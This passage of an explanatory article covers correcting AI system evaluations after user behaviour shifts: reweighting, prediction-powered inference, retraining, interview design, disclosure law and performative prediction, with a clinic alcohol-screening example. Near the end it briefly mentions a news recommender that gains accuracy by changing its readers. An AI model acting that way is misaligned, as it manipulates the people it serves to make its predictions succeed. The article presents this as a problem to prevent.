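If a pilot shows that an old score is no longer accurate, the owner can correct the score, retrain the system or change the conversation. The options that need the least new data also fix the least. In the worst version of the clinic example, the screening tool detects 66% of heavy drinkers in the nurse's interviews but only 42.5% in the AI's interviews, because fewer patients mention their drinking and those who do say less about it.

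### Reweighting the old interviews

Reweighting keeps the old test results and changes only how much each one counts. Each type of message x gets the weight

w(x) = pA(x) / pH(x)

which is its share of messages to the AI divided by its share of messages to a person. A type that is twice as common with the AI therefore counts double.

Suppose the old test covered 200 heavy drinkers, of whom 140 mentioned their drinking to the nurse and 60 didn't. The tool caught 126 of the 140 and 6 of the 60. With the AI, only half of heavy drinkers mention their drinking, so each patient who mentioned it gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and each silent patient gets 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. The corrected score is

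(126 × 0.71 + 6 × 1.67) / 200 ≈ 50%

This removes the 16 points of input shift but leaves the score 7.5 points too high. The old interviews contain the fuller answers that patients gave the nurse, and reweighting the interviews cannot change those answers into ones like "just a few beers".

Reweighting also costs precision, because the result now leans heavily on the 60 silent patients. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

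(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over all the cases. Here it is 200² / 238 ≈ 168, so the 200 weighted cases are about as informative as 168 ordinary ones. The loss is much larger if a type was rare in the old data. If only 20 of the 200 had stayed silent with the nurse, each would need a weight of 5, and the effective sample size would be 72. A single unusual patient among those 20 could then move the score by 2.5 points.

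The evaluator also has to know the new mix. A bank that sorts messages by topic can count the topics in its chatbot's logs without knowing whether any answer was right. The clinic's score covers only heavy drinkers, so it needs blood tests to find out how many of them mention drinking to the AI. With those results, it could score the tool directly on the AI interviews. Reweighting is more useful to the clinic before launch, to try out guesses about the mix. If it expects 45% to 60% of heavy drinkers to mention their drinking, the tool would catch 46% to 58% of them, which is below the required 60% even without any conditional shift.

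Reweighting also can't handle patients who type "skip" at every question if nobody did so with the nurse, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The evaluator can still calculate limits on the overall score. If these patients make up 10% of heavy drinkers and the tool catches half of the rest, that score must be between 45% and 55%.

### Labelling a sample of the new conversations

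The most direct correction is to obtain true labels for some AI interviews. If blood tests identify 200 heavy drinkers and the tool flagged 85 of them, the score is 42.5%, with a standard error of

√(0.425 × 0.575 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 49%. Terse patients and those who type "skip" are all in the sample, so the result reflects every kind of shift at once. If one patient in five drinks heavily, it takes about 1,000 blood tests.

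Machine labels are much cheaper. A bank, for instance, could have a language model read every chatbot conversation and judge whether the customer's problem was solved, while staff phone a few hundred customers to find out. The model may be biased, so its verdicts can't replace the phone calls, but throwing them away would waste information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both. The true labels serve to measure the machine's bias, which the evaluator then subtracts:

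corrected score = average of f over N conversations − average of (f − Y) over n conversations

Here f is the machine label, Y is the true label, N is the large number of conversations with only a machine label, and n is the small number with both. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator.

In an invented example, the language model judges that the chatbot solved 85% of 10,000 problems. Among 300 other customers, whom staff phoned, the model's figure is 84% and the true figure is 74%. The model is 10 points too generous, so the corrected score is 75%. Its 95% interval is

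± 1.96 √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

With a large N, the interval's width depends mainly on how often the model's results differ from those of the phone calls. If the model wrongly counted 36 of the 300 problems as solved and 6 as unsolved, the interval runs from 71% to 79%. The phone calls alone would give 69% to 79%.

Poor machine labels can make the interval wider, as happened to the bank that corrected its agent's score with simulated customers. That bank got 57% to 73%, while its 200 human results alone gave 56% to 70%. The solution is to trust the machine labels only partly:

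corrected score = true average over n + λ × (machine average over N − machine average over n)

With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the true labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the true labels alone. For the bank's simulated customers, the best λ is about 0.2. The corrected score becomes 63.4%, with an interval from 57% to 70%, so the simulator no longer makes the estimate worse, but it barely improves it.

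*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule. When machine labels are plentiful, they reduce the number of true labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between machine and true labels. An R² of 0.5 halves the number needed. In the phone-call example, R² is about 0.37, and with the best λ the 300 calls give about the same precision as 470 would without machine labels.

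For yes-or-no labels, the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give

R² = p (se − q)² / [(1 − p) q (1 − q)]

where p is the true share of cases, se is the share of them that the machine detects, and q is the share of everyone it flags. The clinic could use its tool's flags as machine labels for estimating how many of its patients drink heavily. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. In the nurse's interviews, where it catches 66% of heavy drinkers, the flags would save about 30% of the blood tests. In the AI interviews, where it catches 42.5%, they would save only 12%. The change in patients' behaviour that made the correction necessary also makes the machine labels less useful for it.

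With few true labels, machine labels that correlate very weakly with them don't help. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for the minimum correlation, (n/2 − 2)^(−1/2), where n is the number of true labels. For 200 true labels, the minimum is about 0.10.

Prediction-powered inference has two conditions that are easy to break here. The true labels must come from the same population as the machine labels. If the clinic took its blood tests from the nurse's patients, it would correct for the errors a machine makes when people talk to a nurse. The machine must also be independent of the labelled sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the bank adjusts its language model until it agrees with the 300 phone calls, the model will look more accurate on those calls than it is on the other 10,000 conversations.

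### Training on more varied messages

Retraining can improve the system itself, whereas a corrected score only shows how well it works now. Zhang and Yu retrained the customer-service model they had first trained on chats between people. Customers' messages to staff had scored higher than messages to chatbots for politeness (by 14.5%), grammar (5.3%) and range of vocabulary (1.4%), but not for informativeness or clarity. Messages to chatbots therefore still contained the information the model needed, but in a style that was rare in its training data.

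Zhang and Yu then had a language model rewrite the 13,000 training messages in two ways without changing their meaning. The target scores for grammar, politeness and vocabulary were one point below the original message's in the terse version and one point above in the polished version. They trained models on the different sets and tested them all on real messages to chatbots. They also tried keeping the original model and rewriting customers' incoming messages to look more like messages to staff.

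| Change | Accuracy compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| Train on original, terse and polished messages | +2.9% |
| Train on polished messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on terse messages only | −2.6% |
| Rewrite incoming messages, no retraining | −1.9% |

These are relative changes, and Zhang and Yu kept the data and the accuracy figures private. If the original model was right 80% of the time, the best one would have been right 82.3% of the time, a gain of about 31 messages out of 1,357. Zhang and Yu mark only the best model's gain as statistically significant. They don't report how much less accurate the original model was on chatbot messages than on human chats, so the gain could make up for most of that loss or only a small part of it.

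Training on terse messages made the model worse at reading terse customers. One likely reason is that the rewriting went too far. The terse versions scored 15.8% lower than the originals for grammar and 12.8% lower for vocabulary, while the real gaps between the two kinds of message were about 5% and 1%. An owner who writes artificial training data should measure the real difference first and aim to match it.

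Zhang and Yu attribute the combined set's success to its variety. They may be right, but the set was also larger, because it contained all three versions of every message. A fair comparison would have given each model the same number of messages. The combined set can't have succeeded by matching chatbot users more closely, because it was on average 44.5% more polite than the original messages to staff.

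Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting incoming messages failed because it lost small clues to what the customer wanted. The method has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, but it would be even riskier in medicine, where a model that expands "bad head since tues" into a courteous paragraph might add or drop a symptom.

For the clinic, training on terser versions of the nurse's interviews could help the tool recognise brief mentions of drinking. At best, this would recover the 7.5 points lost to conditional shift and bring the score to 50%. This training can't help with patients who say nothing about drinking. Training on real AI interviews paired with blood tests might do more, because the tool could learn which indirect signs remain, such as poor sleep or a skipped question. The clinic would then have to test the tool on patients it hadn't used for training.

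### Getting better answers

The clinic can also try to change what patients say. Half of heavy drinkers now mention their drinking to the AI. If those mentions stay brief, 77% would have to mention it for the tool to catch 60% of heavy drinkers, so more than half of those who now stay silent would have to speak up. If follow-up questions made the mentions as detailed as they were with the nurse, 62.5% would be enough, and only one in four of the silent patients would have to speak up.

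The Würzburg researchers recommend that developers show patients examples of good descriptions and program the AI to ask for missing details, according to the University of Würzburg. The university's announcement doesn't report a test of either change.

The Fitbit trial and the survey on tariffs and immigration suggest that asking questions helps, but a general instruction to ask them isn't enough. Hua and colleagues told three medical chatbots to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent a case was, object to unsafe plans, send patients to the right level of care and end with a summary for a clinician. All 12 conversations then began with at least three relevant questions, up from 8, and 10 included a summary, up from none. But the chatbots still sometimes missed decisive facts. The clinic should therefore write its essential questions into the interview instead of relying on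 the AI to come up with them. Patients may also answer a direct question about drinking with a short reply like "sometimes", which the tool has rarely had to process, so the clinic has to measure the tool's success rate again.

Showing patients an example answer could make their own answers more or less accurate. "Two or three beers most evenings, more at weekends" shows patients how much detail to give, but it may also suggest what amount is normal, and some might copy it. The clinic could randomly show patients this example, an example about sleep, or no example, and compare their answers with blood tests.

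The evidence for telling people what the system assesses is better in hiring. In the experiments by Goergen and colleagues and by Protte and Mir Djawadi, people treated a machine much like a person once they had questioned their beliefs about it or knew how it checked their reports. They received no list of phrases that would improve their results in either experiment. A clinic might tell patients that it asks about drinking because alcohol affects their treatment, without explaining which words trigger a flag.

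### What the law requires people to know

Removing the AI label to bring back the old behaviour would be illegal in many places. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*, so a clinic can't wait until after the interview to tell patients. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading the exception for obvious cases narrowly and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

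The duty applies only to genuine two-way exchanges, so an ordinary questionnaire that just collects answers is exempt. The clinic could therefore move the drinking questions from the conversation to a form, where people tend to be franker than with a human interviewer. It would have to test whether a form also gets franker answers than an AI interviewer.

In the United States, disclosure rules depend on the state and the kind of chatbot. Since September 2025, Maine has required a notice if a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. In Utah, sellers must disclose the AI if a customer asks, while state-regulated professionals who use generative AI in high-risk interactions must disclose it prominently at the start (DLA Piper, 2026). A clinic's AI interviewer could well fall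 under this stricter rule. California's 2019 law applies only when a bot knowingly deceives someone to encourage a sale or influence an election, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*.

Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require disclosure. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that three are in force and nine take effect in 2027. Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes, so most wouldn't cover a bank's customer-service assistant.

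Owners should therefore run their tests with the notice they will have to show. They can still choose what else the welcome screen says, such as who will read the answers and how long the clinic will keep them. The clinic could compare several honest wordings to see which gets the fullest answers.

### When people adapt to the correction

People may respond to the corrected system in new ways, and the owner then has to correct it again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for models whose predictions influence the outcome. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely.

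Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that work best on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

The process has settled when retraining returns the settings already in use. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

If patients say less only because the welcome screen mentions an AI, D(θ) is the same for every version of the tool, and retraining once is enough. Repeated retraining is necessary when people respond to what the system does, as applicants do when they learn what it rewards.

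Repeated retraining may then make a tool drop a cue and later start using it again. In the earlier hiring example, rehearsed answers cut the accuracy of a tool that looked for talk about steps from 80% to 60%. Rejecting every applicant would also have been right 60% of the time, so a retrained tool might ignore such talk. Applicants would eventually notice and stop rehearsing. Talk about steps would then become informative again, and the tool would return to using it after the next retraining.

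Rewarding the cue less could break the cycle. In that example, the job was worth $1,000 to each applicant, and rehearsing cost at least $100. If applicants believed that talking about steps improved their chances by less than 10 percentage points, none of them would rehearse. The tool would make less use of a good cue, but the cue would stay as reliable as it was with recruiters.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if

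ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly people's data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe how the model calculates its error: γ is how sharply the error curves upward around the best settings, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that number is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In practice, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), developers choose a threshold and stop when the updates become smaller than that.

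A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the lowest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an outcome is more likely in one group of people than in another. Suppose the chances are 70% and 30% before anyone makes a prediction, or 20 points either side of 50%, and each prediction shifts the original chance in the prediction's direction by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. A model trained on the original data predicts 20 points either side. Retraining moves this to 24 points, then 24.8, and it settles at 25. A model that predicted 33 points either side would have a lower average error, because its more extreme predictions would drive the groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict.

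An owner may not want that kind of improvement. The news recommender that gains accuracy by changing its readers has the same problem. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. The method worked in simple test problems but not in their simulated recommender.

People sometimes respond far more strongly than Perdomo and colleagues' condition allows. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still settle if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the developer penalises large predictions. The example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. In the simplest case, each round of retraining gives

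new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where s is the part that comes from the video's quality, b is the strength of the feedback and δ is the penalty. Take s = 1 and b = 1.5, starting from a prediction of 0. Without a penalty, the predictions are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. With δ = 1, they are 0.5, 0.88 and 1.16, and approach 2.

At that point people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 units of time, twice the prediction. The platform's predictions are too low, but they still rank the videos by quality. If the feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the ranking can be wrong too. It is also unclear whether an applicant who rehearses an answer behaves enough like a viewer for the result to apply to hiring.

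Hardt also shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In the example with two groups, the first round changed the prediction by 4 points and the second by 0.8. The ratio of the second change to the first, 0.2, is exactly the strength of the feedback. Real data are noisier, and the ratio becomes misleading if people's behaviour is changing for other reasons, such as the novelty wearing off. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes an extension of the theory in which inaccurate predictions change how people respond to a system by making them trust it less.

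After each correction, the clinic should draw a new random sample from patients' interviews with the new version. Scoring a retrained tool on interviews from the previous version would repeat the mistake of relying on the nurse's interviews. With 200 heavy drinkers per round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 5 points, so the clinic can't reliably detect a change smaller than 10 points. Between rounds, it can track measures that don't require blood tests, such as the share of all patients who mention alcohol and the length of their answers, and order more blood tests if these change.
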